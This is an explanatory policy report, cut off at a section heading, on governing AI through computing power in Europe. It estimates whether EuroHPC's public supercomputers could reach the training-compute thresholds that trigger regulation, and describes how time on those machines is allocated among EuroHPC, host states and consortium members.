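# Compute governance when public supercomputing for AI is spread across many small states

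## What does it mean to govern AI through computing power, and what is EuroHPC?

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the computing power used to develop it. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. To follow this training, a government can look for the chips, the buildings that house them, or the organisations that rent them out. In Europe, a growing part of the supply is public, although writers on compute governance usually picture the provider as a commercial cloud company. The EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and separate centres run the machines, some in small states such as Luxembourg and Slovenia.

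### Why computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with the other inputs to AI development, chiefly data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can then retrieve the copies. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time.

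They argue that compute therefore has four properties. Large amounts of it are detectable. For example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can refuse a user and can disconnect the network as a last resort. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed on a data sheet. And it comes from few suppliers, with a handful of companies dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires. They add that compute matters because more of it reliably brought more capable models, so developers kept paying for it. The amount used in notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months since 2010.

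The same paper acknowledges several limits. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts. The owner would have to monitor its users and report on them, which raises privacy problems. Some narrow models could be dangerous even with very little compute. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and training spread across many sites would be harder to detect. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability by reasoning for longer when used. They still regard training compute as the best measure available before a model's release, and would use it to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models. The argument therefore applies to little beyond the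 largest training runs, and Sastry and colleagues themselves recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

### Knowing the user, knowing the run, stopping the run

An overseer may want several things from compute, and having one of them does not bring the others.

The most familiar aim of compute governance is to know who is using the computing power. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks already follow, would require a compute provider to verify who its customers are, who controls them and what they want the service for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such checks on buyers of compute, alongside a global registry of the hardware. The checks happen before a customer gets access and do not require monitoring what runs on the machine, so a centre could verify every user's identity and still not know that one of them had begun to train a large model.

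The usual proposal for tracking large training runs is training-run reporting, a duty to tell a public authority about any run above a certain size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the goal as a stable state in which governments know of the frontier runs on their territory and have assessed the risks. It argues that the burden on industry would stay light because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and each does so once or twice a year. Either the developer or the computing provider may file the report. But if a developer splits a run between providers, each provider sees only its own part, so someone has to add the parts up to find the run's full size.

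Stopping a run requires control over the chips and enough warning to use it. Proposals for this step rely most heavily on technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes limits built into the hardware that would make an unauthorised run technically impossible or prohibitively difficult. Sastry and colleagues discuss similar devices and warn that some ideas in this field still need fundamental research. The operator of a supercomputer can more simply end a job or close an account, but it is hard for the operator to learn in time which job to end.

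### How to count compute

A rule about "large" training runs needs a unit of measurement. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. The threshold in the EU AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP. Accelerators are the chips that perform these operations. They are built for AI calculations and are usually graphics processing units, or GPUs. Supercomputing centres grant time on them in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour.

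Two formulas connect these quantities. The European Commission (2025) gives both in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments of the training text. Erben and colleagues explain that the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about four. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. The formula ignores a part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed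 count.

In *EuroLLM-9B*, for example, Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025) report training a European language model with 9.15 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens, using 400 H100s of the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. The formula gives 6 × 9.15 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹², or about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The AI Act's threshold is about 45 times higher.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

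compute delivered = accelerators × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer states for the chip. For an H100 it is close to 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers and about double that with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. If 400 H100s run for 16 days, or 1,382,400 seconds, at 40% utilisation, they deliver 400 × 1,382,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, which is again about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. On these assumptions, a run like that of EuroLLM-9B would take roughly two weeks and 153,600 GPU-hours.

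A developer can use the formula based on parameters and tokens because it knows both, though it may treat them as trade secrets. The operator of the machine can use the hardware formula, since it knows how many accelerators it assigned, for how long, and how fast they are. The operator may not know the utilisation, but this can never exceed 100%, so a grant of 153,600 H100-hours has a ceiling of about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit numbers, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 8-bit ones. From the size of the grant alone, the operator could rule out a run above 10²⁵ FLOP on this allocation, but it could not tell whether the developer holds other allocations elsewhere.

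Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula to regulators, partly because it doesn't expose trade secrets. However, it counts all the GPU-hours the chips were used for, including those spent on climate simulations or on running a finished model to answer questions. Neither formula is exact. Where analysts have had to guess some of the inputs, the two results have differed by up to a factor of two, and the Commission accepts a 30% error margin in a developer's own estimate.

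### EuroHPC in outline

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC JU, is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers, funds research and gives users access to the machines. The EU set it up in 2018, and it has run its own affairs since 2020. Countries pool their resources because no European country could develop world-class supercomputing alone, according to the European Commission's overview, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*. The Commission and the member countries, known as Participating States, make decisions through a Governing Board. There were 38 Participating States by June 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), so many are outside the EU. Three EU programmes supply about €4.1 billion, which national contributions match.

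EuroHPC has procured 12 supercomputers, each in a different country. Eleven appear in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest machines. The twelfth, Alice Recoque in France, will arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The machines vary greatly in size. JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, ranks fifth in the world and has roughly 24,000 Nvidia accelerators, as EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026) reports. Slovenia's Vega has 240 of an older type in its main GPU partition, and Bulgaria's Discoverer has 32. All twelve machines use accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, according to EuroHPC JU's list. Chip manufacturing is therefore still concentrated, as Sastry and colleagues describe, but Europe has spread out the next link in the supply chain, the organisations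 that decide who gets to use the chips.

That spread is increasing. A 2024 amendment to the EuroHPC regulation created AI factories, which combine supercomputers suited to AI with support services for companies and researchers. There are 19 in 16 countries, with two each in Germany, Spain and Poland. As of January 2026, 15 of the 19 involved a new AI-optimised machine, and the hosts included Lithuania, Luxembourg and Slovenia (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Another 13 countries have an antenna, a national support office that gives local users remote access to an AI factory's machine abroad. Seven are EU member states, including Belgium and Malta, and six are partner countries, which the European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025) lists as Iceland, Moldova, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, North Macedonia and Serbia. Much larger, industry-led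 AI gigafactories are to follow.

### How public compute differs from a commercial cloud

A cloud company sells computing time to customers who accept its terms and pay. On EuroHPC machines, most users apply for an allocation, a fixed amount of machine time for a named project, and the application can be refused. *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, likens the arrangement to an in-kind subsidy. Start-ups and small firms receive free time for innovation projects, as do publicly funded researchers. Larger companies can pay per use, which looks more like an ordinary sale, and EuroHPC JU refers them directly to the centre that hosts the machine.

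The provider is also a public body with a public purpose. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places EuroHPC among the responses to the "compute divide", the gap between a few companies with vast computing resources and everyone else. Sastry and colleagues would call this "allocation", the use of compute to influence who builds which AI systems. They treat it as a separate capacity from visibility and enforcement, and a body set up to hand out machine time may or may not be well equipped for the other two.

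The provider of compute can be hard to identify. EuroHPC JU owns the supercomputer Alice Recoque. According to EuroHPC JU (2025), the French agency GENCI will manage the project as hosting entity, the French atomic energy commission CEA will operate the machine at its own site, and Dutch and Greek organisations belong to the same consortium. A rule that binds providers of compute would have to specify which of these bodies it covers.

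The money also comes from several governments. In August 2026 EuroHPC awarded a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, a new machine in Finland (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). EuroHPC shares the cost with six countries, according to *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026). One of them is Czechia. Its education ministry is paying €7.37 million, equal to just under 2% of the contract, and Czech researchers and companies gain access in return (IT4Innovations, 2026, *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputers*). A government can thus have a stake in a machine, and users on it, even if the machine is in another country.

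### The question

Does this arrangement make it harder to check users, to learn of large training runs and to stop one? There are two opposing expectations.

One view is that oversight has more gaps when more centres decide who gets computing time, because each has its own staff, habits and national rules. An applicant whom one centre turns away may try another. A developer with allocations on several machines may use a large amount of computing power in total, while each operator sees only a modest share. A small centre may also have no one who could recognise a worrying project.

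The contrary view is that public allocation already reveals more than a commercial sale does. Applicants have to name the people involved, describe the project and justify the amount of computing time before they get access. They may also publish details of the allocation afterwards, which few cloud customers do. For example, *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models with synthetic data, lists the EuroHPC call, grant number, project title and machine (MareNostrum 5) in its acknowledgements.

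Yet the same acknowledgements lend some support to the first view. They also list two allocations from GENCI on the machines of IDRIS, a French computing centre, so one piece of research used public compute in two countries, granted by two bodies. Readers can add up the grants now that the paper is out, but an overseer would need to do so while the work was still running. That depends on whether the granting bodies and computing centres share what they know with someone who can combine it.

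## Could a training run large enough to regulate fit on Europe's public machines?

A few of Europe's public machines could complete a training run large enough to regulate. JUPITER, the German machine, could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days if it did no other work. Three other EuroHPC machines would each need a little over two months, and the machines in the smaller host states would need years. In practice, a project gets only part of a machine, and the best-documented models from EuroHPC systems were trained with far less compute than the threshold.

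### The thresholds in GPU-hours

The estimates below rest on one conversion. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed and 40% utilisation, one GPU-hour yields

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the frontier AI laws of California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. On H100s, 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 GPU-hours, 10²⁵ about 7 million and 10²⁶ about 70 million.

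EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) puts JUPITER's capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, meaning it performs about as well as 24,000 H100 chips. A training run using the whole machine would reach 10²³ FLOP in three hours, 10²⁵ in 12 days and 10²⁶ in four months. The planned AI gigafactories covered by the tender are much larger. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in 29.

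JUPITER would take roughly 24 days to perform 10²⁵ operations at 20% utilisation and roughly eight days at 60%, the two ends of the usual range. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve these times if utilisation stayed the same.

An operator can tell from the size of a grant alone that it is too small for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP if it is below about 1.4 million H100-hours. To rule out such a run, the operator has to assume 100% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, which gives 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour. For a larger grant, the operator would need to know more about the project.

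### Which hosts have a large enough machine

The table applies the same conversion to nine EuroHPC machines, using the accelerator counts in their published specifications. Many have older chips than the H100. By peak 16-bit speed, an Nvidia A100 counts as about 0.31 of an H100, and an AMD MI250X as about 0.38. The last three columns give the number of days each machine would need if the run used the whole machine.

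| Machine (host state) | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Days to 10²³ | Days to 10²⁵ | Days to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (Germany) | about 24,000 GH200 | 24,000 | 0.1 | 12 | 121 |
| LUMI (Finland) | 11,912 MI250X | 4,500 | 0.6 | 64 | 640 |
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 4,480 H100 | 4,500 | 0.6 | 64 | 640 |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 13,824 A100 | 4,300 | 0.7 | 67 | 670 |
| MeluXina (Luxembourg) | 800 A100 | 250 | 12 | 1,160 | 11,600 |
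| Karolina (Czechia) | 576 A100 | 180 | 16 | 1,610 | 16,100 |
| Vega (Slovenia) | 240 A100 | 75 | 39 | 3,860 | 38,600 |
| Deucalion (Portugal) | 132 A100 | 40 | 72 | 7,230 | 72,300 |
| Discoverer (Bulgaria) | 32 H200 | 32 | 90 | 9,040 | 90,400 |

The table leaves out recent and upcoming additions, such as LISA, an upgrade to Leonardo that EuroHPC JU lists among the new entries in the November 2026 TOP500.

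The five smallest machines together have about 580 H100-equivalents, 1.5% of the total. Even if their operators could join them into one system, it would need about 500 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The public supply of compute for training a very large model from scratch is therefore much less scattered than the EuroHPC sites are. It is concentrated in four host countries today, and France will become the fifth when Alice Recoque arrives in 2027.

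A country's size is a poor predictor of how large its public machine is. Finland has fewer than six million people, and its LUMI is in the same class as the Spanish and Italian systems. The bottom of the table will also change, since Luxembourg and Slovenia are among the AI factory hosts due to get new machines. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP within three months, a machine needs about 3,200 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's newer B200 chip has more than twice the H100's 16-bit speed, so roughly 1,400 B200s would be enough. That is an ordinary size for a new AI system, and a small state could afford one.

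Given enough time, each of the four large machines could complete a run at any of the three levels, but 10²⁶ is much less practical than 10²⁵. A run that size would occupy all of LUMI, Leonardo or MareNostrum 5 for close to two years. Because chips age quickly and hosts have hundreds of other projects to serve, only JUPITER could plausibly take it on, and its host would have to turn away nearly all other users for a third of a year.

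### What developers have received and trained

No host normally gives a whole machine to one user for weeks. The 400 H100s that trained EuroLLM-9B were about a tenth of the accelerators in MareNostrum 5, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take two years on that many chips.

Grants are also small by this measure. The Fast Lane gives companies quick access to the AI factories, with a limit of 50,000 GPU-hours per grant. That comes to about 7 × 10²² FLOP on H100s, just under the lowest threshold, and about 2 × 10²² on Leonardo's A100s. A developer would need two Fast Lane grants on H100s to reach 10²³ FLOP and about 140 to reach 10²⁵.

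Competitions have awarded more compute. The Large AI Grand Challenge, an earlier EU contest, required its winners to build a model of at least 30 billion parameters on a European supercomputer within a year, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. One winner, the Latvian language technology company Tilde, received 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI. Adjusted for LUMI's slower chips, this equals about 760,000 H100-hours, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Tilde's finished model, TildeOpen, accounts for about a third of that FLOP total. The rest presumably went on tests and restarts, or was lost to lower utilisation. A grant therefore sets an upper limit on the size of the final run, which is often well below it.

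The next table gives estimates of the training compute of several models trained on public machines. Each estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, using the developers' figures, and is converted into H100-hours assuming 40% utilisation.

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | MareNostrum 5 | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 150,000 |
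| TildeOpen | LUMI | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 250,000 |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 | 22 billion | 4 trillion | 5.3 × 10²³ | 370,000 |
| ALIA-40B | MareNostrum 5 | 40 billion | 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million |
| Apertus-70B | Alps (Swiss national machine) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million |

Every model in the table took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, so public machines already produce models that count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. Smaller models are common too. The reference models that OpenEuroLLM, a large European research consortium, helped to release in 2025 have about 2 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens each, so each took roughly 10²¹ FLOP. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* presents Dragon, a model with 3.6 billion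 parameters, as a success of the programme. Dragon would need more than 4.6 trillion training tokens to pass even 10²³ FLOP.

ALIA-40B, a Spanish model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, is the largest of the EuroHPC models here, at about a fifth of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Apertus came much closer, at more than 60%. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on Alps, a machine in Lugano with more than 10,000 accelerators of the same type as JUPITER's. Alps belongs to Switzerland, not EuroHPC, but it is public compute in a small state. The run used up to 4,096 chips at once. A 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about 70 days on 4,096 H100-equivalents, so Apertus stayed below the threshold because of a choice about the model and its data, not a lack of hardware.

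### A prize that could reach the threshold

EuroHPC's Frontier AI Grand Challenge is more ambitious than any of these. It required a model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, 2026) and encouraged mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Its model will be openly available and cover all 24 official EU languages.

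The winner receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for one year, according to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, a notice from Cineca, the Italian centre that runs Leonardo. Converting this share into GPU-hours requires an assumption about the total. The nine machines in the first table have about 37,900 H100-equivalents. If that is the total, 2.5% is about 950 H100-equivalents, which over a year would supply 8.3 million GPU-hours, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

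The full prize could therefore provide enough computing time for a training run just above the AI Act's threshold. But the organisers promise "up to" 2.5% of the total, and the consortium will use some of its hours for experiments. If the total covers only the time that EuroHPC itself allocates, the prize might be half as large. New machines would increase it.

Whether the model crosses the threshold depends as much on its design as on the size of the grant. If it used all 400 billion parameters for every token, it would cross 10²⁵ FLOP after 4.2 trillion tokens, about as many as EuroLLM-9B was trained on. A mixture-of-experts model that used 40 billion parameters per token could train on ten times as many tokens before crossing. With a third of the prize, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, such a model could still train on 17 trillion tokens, more than Apertus did. EUROPA may well produce a model of the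 advertised size and stay under the threshold.

### Does the size of a run still show what a model can do?

A disclosure in December 2026 weakened this section's assumption that the thresholds identify the models worth watching. Most of the Claude models that the American AI company Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. These included models that set new performance records. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities* responded to OpenAI's proposal to base limits on AI development on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it published Anthropic's own record of that measure.

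Under the assumptions used here, JUPITER, one of Europe's public machines, could complete any training run below 10²⁶ FLOP within four months. By that arithmetic, it could have carried out the training runs behind most of that year's Claude releases.

Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which lets a developer get more ability from the same number of operations. 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Kaplan expects a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. It also reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

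Part of the change comes from training done after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good results. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss, yet scored about 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a rule based only on pretraining would have ranked them in the wrong order.

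*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, so it served well as a proxy for capability. Developers now also rely on synthetic data and on distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI warns that regulatory frameworks often fail to count the compute behind these methods. A public project that distils a commercial model may record a modest run on a EuroHPC machine, while much of the computation that made its model capable took place elsewhere.

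Not everyone concludes that small runs are now enough. A few days before Kaplan's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP and argued that a threshold of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure contradicts the 10²⁷ figure for most of its 2026 releases, though perhaps not for the strongest.

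On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news very bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, and noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the qualifier "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's largest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that the company's next big run may take 1.5 × 10²⁷. JUPITER would need about a year for the first run and five years for the second. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that the largest training runs may still be out of reach for Europe's present machines.

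### What cheaper training does to the thresholds

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, however much the top models use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models and tests on a single scale to measure progress over time, and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The training time on JUPITER would fall from four months to 20 days in the first year and to less than four days in the second.

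Among the small hosts, Luxembourg's MeluXina can supply about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year of uninterrupted work. On the sixfold estimate, a year-long run on that machine would be enough to reach the capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP in about two years' time, without any new hardware. The estimate may not hold for public projects, because leading companies keep many of their methods secret and some improvements may help only in large runs. But even if public projects lag by a year or two, the compute they need for a given capability would still fall.

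Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, see such thresholds as a way to identify models for closer scrutiny, and recommend that regulators update them and add other measures. But lowering the threshold to keep pace with more efficient algorithms would soon bring in more hosts. A sixfold cut to the AI Act's figure would put it at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the compute used to train either ALIA-40B or Apertus. MeluXina could reach that level in a little over six months. After a second sixfold cut, to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, MeluXina would need about a month and Slovenia's Vega three and a half months. Leaving the threshold unchanged would keep the number of relevant hosts small but miss models that become capable with less compute.

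### Research compute and skilled staff

However, the final training run is only part of what it takes to build a leading model, and public projects are weakest in the other parts. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A university team with four months on JUPITER would have enough compute for a Claude-sized run, but it would not know the methods that made Claude's run so productive.

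Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship with a simple model, borrowed from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

Researchers use compute to test their ideas, so researchers and compute are each of limited use without the other. According to the formula, a laboratory with the same staff as its rival and 100 times the research compute would make progress about eight times as fast. If it also had more and better researchers, it would progress even faster. The exponents are assumptions, not measurements, and Tadepalli says the main argument does not depend on this particular equation.

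Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and the facilities around it between July and September 2026. That is more than twenty times the value of the contract for LUMI-AI, the new Finnish machine. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the 8.3 million GPU-hours estimated above for the EUROPA prize would be worth about $17 million. At that quarter's average rate, Anthropic spends this amount in under four hours.

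The gap in hardware is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Colossus 1 opened in the United States. At that pace, it would grow sixteenfold over the 28 months to December 2026. Colossus 1 began with about 100,000 H100s, so the record would now be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than 60 times JUPITER.

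This makes it unlikely that a project on today's EuroHPC machines will produce the world's most capable model, but it is a weaker argument against watching those machines. Methods spread through publications and departing staff, and a project that copies a known result needs far fewer experiments than the laboratory that found it. Tadepalli also concludes that regulators should pay attention to research compute, which a threshold for single runs does not cover. On a shared supercomputer, such research consists of many modest jobs that each look like ordinary use.

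A developer can also skip pretraining and start from a strong model that someone else has published. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, even if every parameter is active. A Fast Lane grant on H100s is enough for three such runs, and MeluXina could complete one in three days.

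## Who decides who may use the machines, and by what procedure?

EuroHPC allocates between a third and a half of the time on each of its supercomputers, and the countries that paid for the rest of the machine allocate the remaining time under their own rules. LUMI, the Finnish machine, has at least twelve separate allocators. A small company that asks EuroHPC for a small amount of computing time gets an answer within two working days, while a very large scientific project can wait six months.

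### How the law divides a machine

EuroHPC's founding law ties computing time to money. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the EU receives time on each machine in proportion to what it paid:

Union share of access time = Union contribution ÷ total cost of the machine

The total cost covers the purchase and running costs. The regulation caps the Union share at 50% for high-end supercomputers and 35% for mid-range ones. The rest is national access time. It goes to the host state or, if several states paid, to the members of a hosting consortium, who agree how to split it.

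EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* gives matching figures for the older machines. EuroHPC manages 35% of the time on the petascale systems, which include Vega, MeluXina, Karolina, Deucalion and Discoverer. It manages up to 50% on the faster pre-exascale systems (LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5) and on JUPITER. Slovenia therefore allocates about 65% of Vega, a larger share than Finland and its partners have of LUMI. But hosts have the most control over the smallest machines. Across the nine machines compared in the previous section, these percentages give EuroHPC about 18,900 of 37,900 H100-equivalents, almost exactly half.

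The Governing Board sets the conditions for Union access time. It must monitor how much of that time goes to each Participating State and each type of user, and it can shift time between categories. The monitoring is meant to keep the distribution fair, so the figures don't have to include what any single project did.

The regulation sets some limits on the national allocators too. It opens the machines to public and private users, but reserves them primarily for publicly funded research and innovation, public-sector work, and innovation by small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Only industrial-grade supercomputers, which EuroHPC buys with private partners, are exempt from this priority.

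### What the hosting entity agrees to

EuroHPC's Governing Board selects a hosting entity after an open call. The criteria include experience with similar systems and the security of the site and its network. Before buying the machine, EuroHPC signs a hosting agreement with the selected entity. EU law governs the agreement, and the law of the host state fills any gaps. The same question about an agreement could therefore have different answers in Luxembourg and Bulgaria, although the EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over disputes in both cases.

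The hosting agreements are fairly uniform. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board approved one model agreement for the AI-optimised machines. An earlier draft for mid-range machines (EuroHPC JU, 2022) has separate sections on security and on the allocation of access time. Every hosting agreement must oblige the centre to protect personal data, trade secrets and other confidential information. A centre would have to consider that duty if it wanted to warn another centre about a suspicious project.

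By 31 January each year, the hosting entity must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on how users spent the machine's time in the past financial year. The wording does not single out the Union's share, so it appears to cover national time too, whereas the equivalent duty for AI gigafactories mentions only Union time. The Board therefore receives usage data from every machine, but late. If JUPITER spent twelve days in early January on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the Board might not receive the annual data until the end of January the next year.

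The hosting entity can add its own rules. CINECA (2024), which runs Leonardo, applies a single access policy to all users of its supercomputers and reserves the right to make reasonable changes to it at any time. A user who does not accept a change may stop using the machines. The hosting entity therefore also controls access for projects that EuroHPC or a national body has already approved.

### Twelve allocators for LUMI

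Twelve allocators, EuroHPC and eleven countries, decide who may use LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland. EuroHPC allocates half of the time. Finland, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland share the other half, and each decides how to hand out its own part. CSC, the Finnish national centre for scientific computing, has a separate role as the machine's operator.

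The allocators' shares of a machine differ greatly in size. If LUMI's 11,912 accelerators ran without interruption for a year, they would supply about 104 million GPU-hours. EuroHPC would have half of these, or 52 million. A country with a 1% share would have about 1 million, enough for about 20 of the largest Fast Lane grants. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 18 million GPU-hours on these chips, so EuroHPC could supply it from its share, but that country could not. The country could still contribute to such a run without knowing it if the developer also held grants from other allocators.

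The regulation requires every EuroHPC supercomputer to be in an EU member state, but any Participating State can belong to a hosting consortium, including Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. Some users of EU-owned machines in the EU therefore get their computing time from a body in a non-EU country, under that country's procedure.

LUMI-AI will probably have fewer allocators, perhaps only EuroHPC and the six countries that share its cost. The nine machines together have at least 19 allocators: EuroHPC, the nine host states, and the nine countries that belong to LUMI's consortium but host none of these machines. The real number is higher because at least one other machine also has a consortium.

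### Who may apply to EuroHPC

EuroHPC began running its own reviews at the end of 2022. Before that, it relied on PRACE, a partnership of European supercomputing countries that had organised similar competitions since 2010. EuroHPC is still building its review system. In November 2026 its Governing Board approved the winner of a tender for a new peer-review platform, according to *Documents*, EuroHPC JU's register of decisions.

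An applicant for Union access time first has to come from an eligible country. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories. They include all 27 EU member states and 17 others:

- Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Faroe Islands
- Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia
- Armenia, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine
- Israel, Tunisia and Türkiye

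A non-EU country's eligibility usually depends on its association with EU funding programmes. For machines bought under EuroHPC's original 2018 regulation, a country generally qualifies if it was associated with Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020. EuroHPC JU explains that British organisations can use several machines because Horizon 2020 helped pay for them. For machines acquired later, the country must be associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme. The Governing Board can also admit international organisations and users from any other country if it finds this justified and in the EU's interest.

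The regulation's rule on users is based on where users reside or where an organisation has its seat or premises. As adopted in 2021, the rule does not mention who owns or controls a company, which matters for any comparison with know-your-customer rules.

Individual calls can add conditions on who leads a project. In an earlier AI call, EuroHPC JU (2024) required the lead researcher to have an employment contract with the applicant organisation until at least three months after the allocation ended, so the organisation still employed a responsible person when the work was over. Applicants filled in an online form and attached a document on the project's scope and plan.

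### Six routes, from two days to six months

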